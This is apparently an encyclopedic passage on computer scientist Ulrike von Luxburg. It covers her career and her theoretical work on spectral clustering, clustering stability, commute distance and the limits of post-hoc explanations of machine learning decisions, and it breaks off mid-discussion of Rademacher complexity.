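# Ulrike von Luxburg: career, research and roles in Tübingen

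## Education and posts from 2001 to the Tübingen professorship

Ulrike von Luxburg, born in 1975, is a German computer scientist who has been Professor for the Theory of Machine Learning at the University of Tübingen since 2015. She is known among researchers for her mathematical work on clustering, the task of dividing data into groups of similar items without being given the correct groups, and for her newer proofs about explanations of machine learning models.

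### What machine learning theory studies

In her dissertation, *Statistical Learning with Similarity and Dissimilarity Functions* (2004), von Luxburg defined learning as inferring general rules from given examples. For example, from a few thousand messages already sorted into junk and real mail, a machine learning algorithm can work out a rule for separating them that a programmer would otherwise have to write. Machine learning theory is the mathematical study of when and why such algorithms work, and when they must fail. According to a profile by the Leopoldina, the German national academy (*Curriculum Vitae Prof. Dr. Ulrike von Luxburg*), her part in it is to prove how far and under which conditions algorithms learn "the right thing".

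The junk mail filter is a case of supervised learning. Each training example consists of a pattern x (the message) and a label y (junk or not), and the algorithm has to find a rule that correctly labels new messages. When the labels are categories, the task is called classification. Everyone agrees on what success means here, so the open questions are about how to achieve it.

Clustering is unsupervised, meaning that the data come without labels. Suppose a shop wants to sort its customers into groups using their purchase records. It could group them by taste, budget or household size, but the records don't show which grouping is right, or even how many groups there are. Von Luxburg points out in the dissertation that both the goal of clustering and the method for reaching it are open questions.

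For both tasks, the theory treats the training data as a random sample from an unknown probability distribution. Researchers can then ask precisely whether the algorithm's result converges as the sample grows and, if so, how fast it converges and whether the limit is a good result. They can also ask whether another sample of the same size would have given a very different result.

In classification the central worry is the gap between two numbers. The risk R(f) of a rule f is its expected error on new data, which nobody can compute because nobody knows the distribution. The empirical risk R_emp(f) is its average error on the training examples, which anybody can compute. A rule that simply memorises its examples has an empirical risk of zero and may still be useless on new ones, a failure that goes by the name of overfitting. Theorists therefore look for guarantees, which often take the form

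R(f) ≤ R_emp(f) + C(F),

where F is the whole family of rules the algorithm may choose from and C(F) measures how flexible that family is. A very flexible family can fit almost anything, so a good fit to the training data says little about new data.

### From mathematics to a doctorate

Von Luxburg studied mathematics at Konstanz, Grenoble and Tübingen and received her Diplom, roughly a master's degree, in 2001, according to the University of Tübingen's *CV and awards*. From 2002 to 2004 she was a doctoral student at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen, in the Department of Empirical Inference, which Bernhard Schölkopf had directed since 2001. Because Max Planck institutes cannot award doctorates, her degree came from the Technische Universität Berlin, where she defended her dissertation on 24 November 2004.

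Schölkopf supervised the work and was one of its three official reviewers, with Stefan Jähnichen and Klaus Obermayer. In her acknowledgements, von Luxburg thanks him for guiding her throughout the doctorate while leaving her free to go her own way. She writes that she is most grateful to Olivier Bousquet and would never have finished without him. She also thanks Alex Smola and Bob Williamson, who invited her to Canberra for half a year and introduced her to machine learning.

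The dissertation has three main parts, which can be read independently. All three concern the function that measures how similar or dissimilar two data points are. One part is about spectral clustering, a method that links similar points in a graph and identifies groups from the eigenvectors of a matrix built from that graph. This part examines whether the method's results converge to a sensible limit as the amount of data grows.

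A short section within that part disputes how several papers of the time used a 1977 theorem by Baker. They cited it as evidence that the eigenvalues of kernel matrices, which are tables of pairwise similarities, converge as the sample grows. Baker had proved his theorem for points that an analyst places deliberately, for instance at even intervals along a line, whereas data points fall at random. To extend the proof to random points, one would have to divide the space into n pieces of equal probability, each containing exactly one data point, and even the widest piece would have to shrink to nothing as n grows. Von Luxburg believed this to be impossible in general. The convergence itself was not in doubt, since Koltchinskii and Giné had proved it another way.

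The last part is about choosing the settings of a support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. If someone already has the data points but not their labels, one can send them the boundary and let them read the labels off it. When there is a wide gap between the classes, a rough description of the boundary is enough, so the message is short. She used this idea to define "compression coefficients", which measure how much a given boundary shortens the message, and tested them on benchmark data. They predicted fairly accurately which settings would give the lowest error on new examples.

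### Classifying when only distances are known

The remaining part, joint work with Bousquet, addresses the practical problem of how to classify objects when one has only the distances between them. Many objects, such as strings of text, have no natural coordinates, but one can count how many edits turn one string into another and use that count as a distance. A set with a distance is a metric space if the distance is never negative, is zero only between a point and itself, is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct way).

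The support vector machine places a flat boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points on either side. The width of the empty strip between them is the margin. This approach can serve as a model for a metric space with no further structure, but it cannot be applied there directly because such a space has no flat surfaces.

Von Luxburg and Bousquet (2003), in *Distance-based classification with Lipschitz functions*, replaced the flat boundary with a condition on steepness. Their rule gives every point x a number f(x) and sorts points by its sign. The function f has to be a Lipschitz function, which means that for some constant L and all points x and z,

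|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ L · d(x, z).

Here d is the distance, and L limits how quickly the values can change, so two points that are close together must get similar values.

Suppose f is at least +1 on the training points of one class and at most −1 on those of the other, with the boundary where f is zero. Between a training point x and a boundary point z, the value of f changes by at least 1, so 1 ≤ L · d(x, z). Every training point is therefore at least 1/L from the boundary, and finding the widest margin means finding the function with the smallest L.

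In the simplest case, one can write down a solution. Let D be the shortest distance between two training points of opposite classes. The function must rise from −1 to +1 over that distance, so L must be at least 2/D. For a new point at distance d₊ from the nearest positive example and d₋ from the nearest negative one, let f = (d₋ − d₊)/D, cut off at +1 and −1. This function meets all the requirements with L exactly 2/D. If D is 4 and the new point lies 3 from the nearest positive example and 5 from the nearest negative one, its value is 0.5 and it counts as positive. The sign of f depends only on which class has the closer example, so this margin-maximising classifier is the nearest-neighbour rule, one of the oldest and simplest in the field.

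In the journal version, *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions*, von Luxburg and Bousquet (2004) generalise this by placing the metric space inside a Banach space (a vector space with a notion of length) without changing any distances. They show that Lipschitz functions on the original points correspond to linear functions on the larger space, so ordinary large-margin reasoning applies there. They also prove that some solution always has a form that uses only distances to training points, and they give error guarantees of the kind described above. The support vector machine and the linear programming machine are special cases, along with the nearest-neighbour rule.

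The result is valuable more for this unification than for any new tool it gives practitioners. The framework did not show how to compute such classifiers efficiently on large data, and later researchers worked on that problem.

The 2003 paper "Distance-based classification with Lipschitz functions" won von Luxburg her first prize, the Mark Fulk Award at that year's Conference on Learning Theory (COLT) in Washington. Her CV lists a best student paper award at the conference but doesn't name the paper. The title appears in the *News & Awards* list of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

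### Darmstadt and the Max Planck research group

In her first post after the doctorate, von Luxburg headed the Data Mining Group at Fraunhofer IPSI, an institute for publication and information systems in Darmstadt, in 2005 and 2006. IPSI began in 1988 as part of the GMD, the German national research centre for information technology, where it worked on multimedia information and electronic publishing, according to an announcement on the science news service idw. It closed in 2006.

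Die Junge Akademie's publication list includes von Luxburg's 2005 work with Matthias Hein and Jean-Yves Audibert on the convergence of graph Laplacians, the matrices used in spectral clustering, and her 2006 work with Shai Ben-David and David Pal on the stability of clustering. The first version of her tutorial on spectral clustering also dates from 2006.

In 2007 she returned to Tübingen, where she led a Max Planck research group for learning theory until 2012. Her CV places the group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems for the whole period, but her 2007 papers name the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *New name, new orientation* recounts that the Max Planck Society gave that name to its Institute for Metals Research in Stuttgart on 18 March 2011, added a second site in Tübingen and turned the research towards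 learning, vision and robotics. Schölkopf transferred there from Biological Cybernetics, which continued as a separate institute. Most likely, von Luxburg's group changed institutes along with his department, and her CV uses the later name for all five years.

The group studied clustering, mainly on neighbourhood graphs, which link data points to their k nearest neighbours. The "symmetric" version links two points if either is among the other's k nearest neighbours; the "mutual" version requires both to be. Ideally, each cluster forms one connected piece, with no links between clusters. If k is too small, clusters split into several pieces, and if it is too large, separate clusters become linked. *Cluster Identification in Nearest-Neighbor Graphs* (2007), a technical report from the group's first year, bounds the probability that the graph identifies the clusters correctly and uses these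 bounds to predict the best k for both versions.

In 2007, von Luxburg gave almost three and a half hours of lectures on clustering, which have drawn more than 86,000 views, according to VideoLectures' *ulrike von luxburg* page. From 2008 to 2013 she belonged to the Junge Akademie, the academy for young scientists that the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences and Humanities and the Leopoldina run together. She also served on its executive board.

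### The Heisenberg professorship in Hamburg

In 2012 von Luxburg became Heisenberg Professor for Machine Learning at the University of Hamburg. The Heisenberg scheme is run by the Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft (DFG), Germany's main public funder of research, for people who qualify for a professorship but do not yet have one. Leading an independent junior research group is one way to qualify. Under the current terms, given in the DFG's leaflet *Heisenberg Programme* (2025), the DFG funds the professorship for up to five years, and the university must commit beforehand to financing it afterwards. That commitment makes the professorship a route to a permanent chair, whereas the scheme's fellowships only fund research time.

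Her Heisenberg project, which the DFG funded from 2011 to 2015, was a statistical analysis of neighbourhood graphs. In its publications, listed in the DFG's record *Statistische Analyse von Nachbarschaftsgraphen* (2015), she worked with less and less information about the data. With Morteza Alamgir she studied how to estimate the density of data from a graph that records which points are neighbours but not how far apart they are. Two papers from 2014, one with Terada and one with Kleindessner, are about ordinal embedding, which means mapping the data using only knowledge of which distances are larger than others. A 2015 paper with Kleindessner is about the dimension of a data set, again without distances. She was now studying how much can be learned without the distance measurements that her dissertation, ten years earlier, had assumed were available.

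A second DFG project, which ran from 2012 to 2020, studied data in the form of graphs. Von Luxburg led it with the statistician Gilles Blanchard as part of a research unit in mathematical statistics. The University of Tübingen's *Multi-scale analysis of graphs* lists links between web pages, contacts between people and interactions between neurons as examples of such data. Standard statistical methods are hard to apply to graphs because a graph has no ready-made distances or norms and its parts depend on each other in complicated ways. One strand of the project adapted wavelets, which break a signal down by location and scale, to graphs. Another developed two-sample tests, which assess whether the same mechanism generated two collections of graphs. Neuroscientists face this question when they compare the brain networks of patients with those of healthy people.

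Von Luxburg became directly involved in neuroscience through SFB 936, a large Hamburg research centre that the DFG funded from 2011 to 2023. According to the DFG's *SFB 936* entry, the centre's guiding hypothesis is that behaviour depends mainly on how networks of neurons interact, and much less on what single brain areas do locally. She took part in project Z03, which provided a central service to the other teams. The project worked with EEG and MEG, which record the brain's electrical and magnetic activity from outside the head. According to the DFG's *Analysis and modeling of multi-site interactions in the brain (Z03)* entry, it helped the teams identify the sources of these recordings, measure the connections between brain regions and build computer models of the resulting network.

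It is less clear when she joined. The Leopoldina's CV gives 2015 to 2023, the project's full term. The DFG lists her as a project head only from February 2019, and the centre's own page, SFB 936's *THEMATIC AREA Z*, lists three other people for 2015 to 2019. If she was involved while in Hamburg, it can only have been at the very end of her time there, and her formal role probably began after she had left.

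She left after three years, in 2015, to take the chair in Tübingen, where she had finished her mathematics degree, written her dissertation and led her first research group on learning theory.

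## Clustering theory and the results that made her known

Von Luxburg had worked on clustering for more than a decade when she took the Tübingen chair in 2015. Her best-known results are about spectral clustering, a method that dates back to 1973, when Donath and Hoffman suggested using eigenvectors to split graphs. She explained the method to a wide audience and proved when users can trust its results.

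### How spectral clustering works

The usual starting point for clustering is the k-means algorithm. It places k centres among the data, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. This suits compact, roundish clusters, but it cannot separate, say, two intertwined spirals. Spectral clustering can, because it gives the points new coordinates before running k-means. Von Luxburg sets out the steps in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007):

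1. Build a similarity graph. Every data point becomes a vertex, and an edge with weight w_ij links points i and j if they are similar.
2. Form the graph Laplacian L = D − W. The matrix W holds the weights, and D holds each point's degree, the sum of its weights, on the diagonal.
3. Compute the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list f of numbers, one per point, that L merely rescales: Lf = λf, where λ is the eigenvalue.
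4. Describe each point by its k entries in these eigenvectors, and run k-means on the new coordinates.

The method works because of an identity. For any list f,

fᵀLf = Σ w_ij (f_i − f_j)²,

with the sum running over all edges. The result is small when linked points have similar numbers. If the graph consists of k separate pieces, any list that is constant on each piece gives exactly zero, and the new coordinates put all the points of a piece in the same place. K-means then has an easy job.

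Real clusters usually have some links between them. Take two triangles, with points 1, 2, 3 and points 4, 5, 6, joined by a single edge between 3 and 4, and let all weights be 1. The smallest eigenvalue is 0, and its eigenvector has the same entry everywhere, which is no help. The second eigenvalue is (5 − √17)/2 ≈ 0.44, with an eigenvector proportional to

(1, 1, 0.56, −0.56, −1, −1).

One can check this at point 1, which has degree 2 and neighbours 2 and 3: 2·1 − 1 − 0.56 = 0.44, which is 0.44 times its own entry. The entries are positive in one triangle and negative in the other. The two points at the bridge have entries closer to zero because a large difference across an edge increases the sum.

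The same eigenvector also approximates an optimal cut. Minimising only the total weight of the cut edges often separates a single point from the rest, so researchers add a penalty for unbalanced splits. One such criterion, RatioCut, multiplies the weight of the cut by 1/|A| + 1/|B|, where |A| and |B| are the numbers of points on the two sides. Cutting the bridge gives a RatioCut value of 1 · (1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 0.67, while cutting off one corner gives 2 · (1 + 1/5) = 2.4.

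Finding the best RatioCut is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient algorithm for it in general. Any split can be written as a list f with one positive value on A and one negative value on B, scaled so that the entries sum to zero and their squares sum to n, the number of points. For such a list, fᵀLf equals n times the RatioCut. Minimizing fᵀLf becomes easy if f keeps this scaling but may take more than two values, and the solution is the second eigenvector of L. In the example, the true split gives 6 · 0.67 = 4, while the eigenvector, scaled to the same length, gives 6 · 0.44 ≈ 2.6 by using values in between. The signs of the eigenvector's entries then determine which points go in A and which in B.

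That last step comes without any guarantee. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* includes a counterexample by Guattery and Miller, the "cockroach graph", which looks like a ladder with some rungs missing. The best split goes across the ladder and cuts two edges. Unnormalised spectral clustering instead splits it lengthwise through all the remaining rungs, so the number of edges it cuts, relative to the best split, grows in proportion to the size of the ladder. Von Luxburg thinks people like the method because it reduces to standard linear algebra, not because its solutions are especially good.

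### Why the normalised version is safer

A normalised version replaces L with D⁻¹L. It approximates a different criterion, the normalised cut, which measures the size of a group by the sum of its points' degrees instead of the number of points. The criterion can be described using a random walk that follows an edge at each step, chosen with probability proportional to its weight. The normalised cut is the probability that a walk in A leaves A in one step, plus the same probability for B. In the example, each triangle has a total degree of 7, and the chance of crossing the bridge is 1/7 from either side.

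Both versions had advocates, and arguments about graphs could justify either. In *Consistency of spectral clustering* (2008), von Luxburg, Mikhail Belkin of Ohio State University and Bousquet treated the choice as a statistical question. They took up the question of consistency from her dissertation, which is whether the clusters converge to a sensible division of the whole space from which the data come. Outside parametric models, theorists had examined this for only two kinds of clustering algorithm. One was k-means, where the guarantee covered only the best possible solution, which practical algorithms often miss.

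The Laplacian gains a row and a column with every new data point, so it cannot approach a fixed matrix. Von Luxburg and her co-authors therefore treated each eigenvector as a function that assigns a number to every data point, and asked whether these functions approach a function on the whole space. In this setting, the matrices approach operators, which act on functions as matrices act on lists of numbers. The eigenvectors converge if their eigenvalues are separated from the rest of the operator's spectrum.

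In the normalised case, every eigenvalue other than 1 is isolated, and the clusters converge under mild conditions. For the widely used Gaussian similarity, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size. In the unnormalised case, the spectrum contains an interval consisting of all the values the degrees take in the limit, and the eigenvalues used for clustering must lie outside it. If one of them doesn't, its eigenvector ends up close to zero at all but one point, and the algorithm separates that point from the rest. For some similarity functions, no useful eigenvalue lies outside the interval. Nobody can verify the condition on a finite sample, because it concerns the limit.

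*A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* gives an example in which changing one setting, the width of the Gaussian similarity, could ruin the result for somebody looking for four clusters. The data are 200 points from four clusters. At a width of 1, four eigenvalues lie below the smallest degree, and their eigenvectors are usable. At a width of 2 there are three, and at a width of 5 only two.

The advice to users is to choose the normalised version, specifically D⁻¹L, though the choice hardly matters if all points have roughly the same degree. Anyone who uses the unnormalised version should at least check that the eigenvalues are well below the smallest degree, as in the example of the two triangles, where the eigenvalue is 0.44 and the smallest degree is 2. *Lecture Notes on Spectral Graph Methods* (2016) presents the result informally as an explanation of why spectral clustering works.

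The theorem assumes that every pair of points has a similarity above some positive minimum. It therefore does not cover nearest-neighbour graphs, which give most pairs a similarity of zero. This gap matters in practice because von Luxburg's tutorial recommends trying these graphs first.

### Stability and the number of clusters

For all these methods, the analyst must choose k, the number of clusters. One popular way is to judge each k by its stability. The analyst draws several random subsamples, clusters each into k groups, measures how much the groupings differ, and picks the k with the smallest difference. If the data form four clusters at the corners of a square, only k = 4 gives the same grouping every time. With k = 2, the algorithm might split the square horizontally on one sample and vertically on the next. With k = 5, it must break up one of the clusters, and which one varies from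 sample to sample.

Von Luxburg, with Shai Ben-David and Dávid Pál of the University of Waterloo in Canada, showed in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (2006) that this reasoning depends on the symmetry of the square. They studied how algorithms that search for the grouping with the best score on some objective behave as the sample grows. If only one grouping has the best score, every large sample leads to it, and the algorithm is stable whether or not k makes sense. Instability arises when several groupings tie for the best score, which typically requires symmetric data.

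One of their examples has points spread evenly over two intervals, from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16, which form two clusters. With k = 3, k-means can split either interval equally well, so it is unstable, as an analyst would hope when k is wrong. But if a little of the data moves from the left interval to the right, splitting the right one becomes the better option, and k-means is stable even though k is still wrong. Since real data are rarely perfectly symmetric, they concluded that stability is a poor tool for choosing k.

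Von Luxburg later took a milder view. The theorem is about an idealised k-means that always finds the best grouping, whereas the real algorithm starts from random centres and can settle on a worse one. *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm* (2009), by Bubeck and colleagues including von Luxburg, analyses the real algorithm. It proves that for two well-separated bell-shaped clusters on a line, with suitable starting centres, k = 2 is stable. With k = 3, about half of the runs split one cluster and half split the other, so in this setting instability does show that k is too large.

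In her overview *Clustering stability* (2010), she called the earlier negative result "essentially an artifact" of the idealised setting, and was cautiously optimistic about data with a few (around ten, not a hundred) well-separated, roundish clusters. If k is too small, the result can be stable or unstable, depending on fine details of the data. She also noted that raw instability scores rise with k even when the data have no clusters, and that nobody had thoroughly compared the many ways of computing them. Instability is therefore a reasonable warning against a particular k, but a stable result is only weak evidence that k is right.

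### The choice of graph

Consistency guarantees that the clusters converge, but the limit depends on how the user builds the graph. Von Luxburg studied this dependence with Markus Maier, then at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, and Matthias Hein of Saarland University. Their first results appeared in *Influence of graph construction on graph-based clustering measures* (2008), followed by a longer paper, *How the result of graph clustering methods depends on the construction of the graph* (2011).

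They compared the nearest-neighbour graph with the r-graph, which links all pairs of points closer than a radius r. They fixed a flat boundary S through the space and worked out what the normalised cut along S approaches as the data grow. Let p be the density of the data and d the number of dimensions. Up to scaling, the weight of the cut edges approaches

- ∫ p^(1 − 1/d) along S for the nearest-neighbour graph, and
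- ∫ p² along S for the r-graph.

The square arises because doubling the density of the data doubles both the number of points and the number of neighbours each has within the radius, so there are four times as many edges. In the nearest-neighbour graph, each point has about k edges regardless of density, but those edges are shorter in dense regions, so fewer of them cross S.

On a line, where d = 1, the exponent 1 − 1/d is zero, so the density at the boundary drops out of the formula and only the balance between the two sides matters. The best cut in the limit then puts half of the data on each side, which is not what most people mean by finding clusters.

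The difference also shows up on ordinary samples. Maier and colleagues drew 2,000 points at a time from mixtures of three bell-shaped clusters and used normalised spectral clustering to split them into two groups. With the same type of graph, the groupings for different samples disagreed on at most about 0.5% of points. Groupings from different types of graph disagreed on 35% of points in one dimension and 49% in two. Two such groupings can disagree on at most 50% of points, because the labels are interchangeable, so the two-dimensional results were almost unrelated.

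So the graph is part of the definition of a cluster, even when a user picks it by habit. It makes sense to run the clustering on both kinds of graph and check whether the groups stay the same. The proofs cover only flat boundaries, and the authors admitted that they had little intuition about when the effect would show up in practice.

### Commute distance on large graphs

Another finding overturned von Luxburg's own earlier assessment of commute distance, which is the expected number of steps a random walk on a graph takes to get from one point to another and back. Commute distance reflects all the routes between two points, not just the shortest, so *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* described it as seemingly very well suited to clustering. It works well on the two triangles. The round trip between points 1 and 2, which are in the same triangle, takes about 9 steps on average, while the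 one between points 1 and 6, which are in different triangles, takes about 33.

Von Luxburg, Radl and Hein (2010), in *Hitting and commute times in large graphs are often misleading*, proved that this breaks down on large graphs. Agnes Radl was a colleague at the Max Planck institute. If C is the commute distance between points u and v, and vol(G) is the sum of all degrees in the graph, then

C / vol(G) ≈ 1/d_u + 1/d_v,

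where d_u and d_v are the degrees of the two points. Nothing else about the graph matters.

An electrical analogy makes this plausible. If every edge is a wire with a resistance of 1, the left-hand side of the formula is exactly the resistance between u and v. Current leaves u through d_u parallel wires, with a combined resistance of 1/d_u, and reaches v through d_v more, with a combined resistance of 1/d_v. In a large, well-connected graph, there are so many routes in between that they add almost no resistance. In the two triangles, by contrast, all current from one to the other has to cross a single bridge. The formula gives 1 for both pairs, while the true values are 0.67 and 2.33.

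If distance depends only on degrees, the point with the highest degree is the nearest neighbour of every other point, which is rather absurd. In simulations, about 1,000 points were often enough to bring the distance very close to the formula, and the effect was stronger in high-dimensional data. It also occurs in random graphs with two planted clusters. The authors advised against using the raw commute distance even on graphs of moderate size. Their result does not cover graphs with a severe bottleneck, or networks in which some points keep only a few links however large the network becomes.

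The formula also saves computation, since calculating all commute distances exactly takes on the order of n³ operations and the formula takes almost none. This helps when researchers need the distances for another purpose, such as removing edges from a graph while preserving its connectivity. The survey *Random Walks* (2020) cites the result as a reason to doubt approximations of the commute distance, and calls computing the distance on large graphs an open challenge. That seems to misplace the problem, because the approximation is accurate and the exact distance is just as uninformative.

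### "Clustering: Science or Art?"

Mathematics doesn't settle what makes a clustering good, a question von Luxburg and her co-authors repeatedly encountered in this work. In December 2009 she helped to organise a workshop on it at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, with Ben-David, Isabelle Guyon, Robert Williamson and others. *Clustering: Science or Art?* (von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon, 2012), which shares the workshop's name, asks whether a general, scientifically sound procedure could compare the quality of clustering algorithms.

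They answer that any such procedure has to take into account why the user is clustering and what happens to the groups afterwards. They argue that clustering should not be treated as "an application-independent mathematical problem". Grouping the shop's customers by budget may be excellent for setting prices but useless for recommending books.

Earlier, in *Towards a Statistical Theory of Clustering* (2005), von Luxburg and Ben-David had proposed requirements that any clustering of sampled data should meet. It should reveal structure in the data rather than accidents of the sample, and it should become more reliable as the sample grows. These requirements are compatible with the later argument. They can rule out a method, as the consistency result rules out unnormalised spectral clustering in many cases, but when several methods meet them, they don't determine which to use. For example, normalised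 clustering on two different graphs can pass both times, with a different stable answer for each graph.

Many people cluster data to get a first impression, before they have any use in mind, so they can't judge the groups by their use. Judging by use also makes it harder to apply conclusions about an algorithm from one field to another. But a user can still state what the groups are for, and whether they should be, say, compact or separated by clear gaps, and then test methods against that. On balance, the argument is convincing about ranking algorithms, and it leaves plenty of room for general theory about which ones to avoid.

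### The tutorial and the prizes

*A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* earned von Luxburg the Bernoulli Prize for 2022/23, some fifteen years after it appeared. The Bernoulli Society for Mathematical Statistics and Probability awards the prize for an outstanding survey article in statistics. The tutorial requires only basic linear algebra. In it, von Luxburg derives the algorithms in several independent ways and openly acknowledges what was then guesswork, including her own rules of thumb for building the graph.

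Her papers won five student paper prizes between 2004 and 2008. According to her own list at the University of Tübingen, she received the NIPS 2004 prize herself and co-authors received the other four. Hers was most likely for an early version of the consistency work. Matthias Hein won at COLT 2005, Dávid Pál at COLT 2006 for the paper on stability, and Markus Maier twice, at ALT 2007 (a conference on algorithmic learning theory) and at NIPS 2008 for the paper on graph construction. The Leopoldina's CV lists the prizes without naming the recipients, which could give the impression that she received all five.

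## The Tübingen research group and its work on explainability

In Tübingen, von Luxburg's main subject has shifted from clustering to explanations of decisions made by machine learning models. In both areas, nobody has a correct answer to compare the output with. Von Luxburg describes her research as uncovering the hidden assumptions of algorithms, giving guarantees for some and proving that others systematically fail. Her group now applies this approach mainly to explainable machine learning.

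### Comparison-based learning and the group's members

The group also studies comparison-based learning, which uses answers such as "A is more like B than like C" instead of measured features. Most listeners can say which of two songs is closer to a third, but few could express the similarity as a number. In *Boosting for Comparison-Based Learning*, Michaël Perrot, then a postdoc in the group, and von Luxburg built a classifier from such answers alone. Suppose song B is labelled jazz and song C rock. A crude rule labels a new song jazz if it is closer to B, labels it rock if it is closer to C, and abstains if nobody has made the comparison. One such rule is a poor classifier, but a standard technique called boosting combines many of them into an accurate weighted vote. Perrot and von Luxburg proved an error guarantee and a lower bound on the number of comparisons needed. The paper won a distinguished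 paper award at IJCAI 2019, a leading AI conference.

The University of Tübingen's *Former members of the "Theory of Machine Learning" group* lists Damien Garreau and Debarghya Ghoshdastidar, along with Perrot, among the former postdocs. The former doctoral students include Siavash Haghiri, Michael Lohaus, Luca Rendsburg, Leena Chennuru Vankadara, Solveig Klepper and Moritz Haas. The last three had already written their master's theses in the group. Balázs Szabados, who also wrote a thesis there as a student, now works at the Institute for Computer Science and Control in Budapest.

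Sebastian Bordt wrote his doctorate under von Luxburg's supervision and co-authored most of her papers on explanations. In October 2026 he was still in Tübingen, at the university and the Tübingen AI Center. He also works on language models. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2025), one of his studies with von Luxburg, examines test questions that leak into a model's training data, which evaluators usually expect to inflate its scores. The researchers deliberately added test questions to the training data, up to 144 times each. This raised scores when the amount of training data matched the model's size according to a common rule of thumb. With more than five times as much data, the models could forget even questions repeated 144 times. Many current models are trained on that much data, so a small leak does not necessarily invalidate a test.

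### Explaining a refused loan

Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan to an applicant who earns €30,000. The decision function, the rule by which the trained model turns an application into a score, may combine dozens of features in ways that nobody can understand by inspecting it. A local post-hoc explanation is an account of this one decision, produced after it is made.

SHAP and LIME, two popular methods, score each feature's contribution to the decision, which the bank might translate as "your low income counted most against you". LIME fits a simple model to the decision function near the applicant, while SHAP compares her with a reference population. A counterfactual explanation describes a similar application that would have succeeded, for example "with an income of €40,000, you would have received the loan". These methods can in principle work on any model, and the bank can keep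 the model secret.

Von Luxburg's first results in this area were partly reassuring. With Garreau she showed in 2020 that LIME recovers the right coefficients, up to scaling, if the decision function is linear, though badly chosen settings can make it miss important features. With Bordt she showed in 2023 that SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly if the model adds those contributions together. Both guarantees apply to simple models, which people least need explained.

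### Opposing interests

Von Luxburg and Bordt wrote *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) with the philosopher Eric Raidl and Michèle Finck, a law professor with whom von Luxburg now helps to run an institute for AI and law. The paper centres on the conflict of interest that arises when a bank explains a decision to an applicant who may want to challenge it. They argue that the bank has no incentive to reveal a reason the applicant could use against it. Many explanations fit the same decision, so the bank can choose among them without lying.

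The team's experiments show that a single prediction can have many different explanations. Using US census data, the team trained a model to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, and applied four explanation algorithms to its prediction for one person. SHAP gave a large weight to age, while DiCE gave the largest weight to capital gains. On a German credit data set with 20 features, the team found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person.

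The bank also chooses the model, and two models that make similar decisions can have very different explanations. For a typical person in the credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals for one model also worked for another with similar accuracy (76% against 74%). On a diabetes data set, two models made the same prediction for 94% of patients, yet their SHAP explanations could differ even for those patients. On breast cancer data, SHAP explanations of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same kind of model trained on random labels, which was 36% accurate.

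Since no single explanation is the correct one, an outsider could hardly object if banks manipulated their explanations, though none of this is evidence that they do. Bordt and colleagues themselves make the comparison with clustering, saying that asking which of two explanations is "more correct" is like asking the same about two clusterings.

An independent examiner would not help much. She would need to query the model to check whether the explanations are related to it, and with that access she could test the model for discrimination directly, without the explanations.

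The criticism does not apply to cooperative uses, such as developers debugging their own model, scientific research and, to some extent, medical diagnosis. In these cases, everybody wants the most helpful explanation, and having several to choose from can be an advantage.

The paper concludes that post-hoc explanations cannot deliver the transparency that EU legislators want in such disputes. It found no general right to an explanation in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The draft AI Act of the time required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, but left open whether this meant explaining individual decisions. The paper called on legislators to be more specific. If the law demanded a strong form of explainability, developers would have to use models simple enough to understand directly. If explanations were only one route to transparency, testing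 by outside examiners might work better.

### Why outsiders cannot check

Applicants might pool the decisions and explanations they received and look for contradictions. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) studied how many cases that would take. They treat an explanation as a region around the applicant and a simple rule that should match the decision function inside that region. An auditor sees a random sample of applicants, with their decisions and explanations, and estimates how often these rules are badly wrong. To judge one rule, she needs several applicants from the same region, so she needs more cases as the regions shrink.

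With many features, the regions can be tiny. If a region covers half the population on each of 20 independent features, it contains 0.5²⁰ of all applicants, or about one in a million. An auditor with 10,000 cases would find another applicant in only about 1% of such regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users cannot audit explanations in this way when the data have many features, even if a campaigning organisation coordinates them.

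The theorem does not cover SHAP, whose explanations do not specify a region. It also assumes that the auditor cannot choose which cases she sees. If she could submit invented applications, she could place them all in one region, but she could then also test the decisions themselves, as the 2022 paper recommends.

### When an explanation carries information

The 2022 argument is about providers with something to hide. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025), by Günther, Szabados and colleagues including Bhattacharjee, Bordt and von Luxburg, showed that an honest provider faces a problem too. The paper starts from the conjecture that if useful local post-hoc explanations exist for all data points, the decision function must already be simple.

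To make "useful" precise, they ask what the recipient learns about the decision function. Let F be the set of functions she considers possible beforehand, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. Once she knows the score for her own application, she can discard every function that gives a different score. Call the remaining set F_predict. The explanation rules out further functions and leaves F_explain. Ruling out a few odd functions is not enough, however. The explanation is informative only if

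R_n(F_explain) < R_n(F_predict).

Here R_n is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit pure noise. Draw n random data points x_i, toss a coin to give each a label σ_i of +1 or −1, and look for the function g in the set that agrees best with the labels. The complexity is the average of this best agreement over all draws:

R_n(F) = E [ sup (1/n) Σ σ_i g(x_i) ],

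where the supremum (sup) is over all g in F. If F contains every function with values between −1 and +1, one of them will fit any labels perfectly, and the complexity is 1. If F contains a single function, agreement and disagreement cancel out on average, and the complexity is 0.

Under this definition, the explanation "we refused the loan because your score was too low" is true but uninformative, because it fits every function in F_predict.

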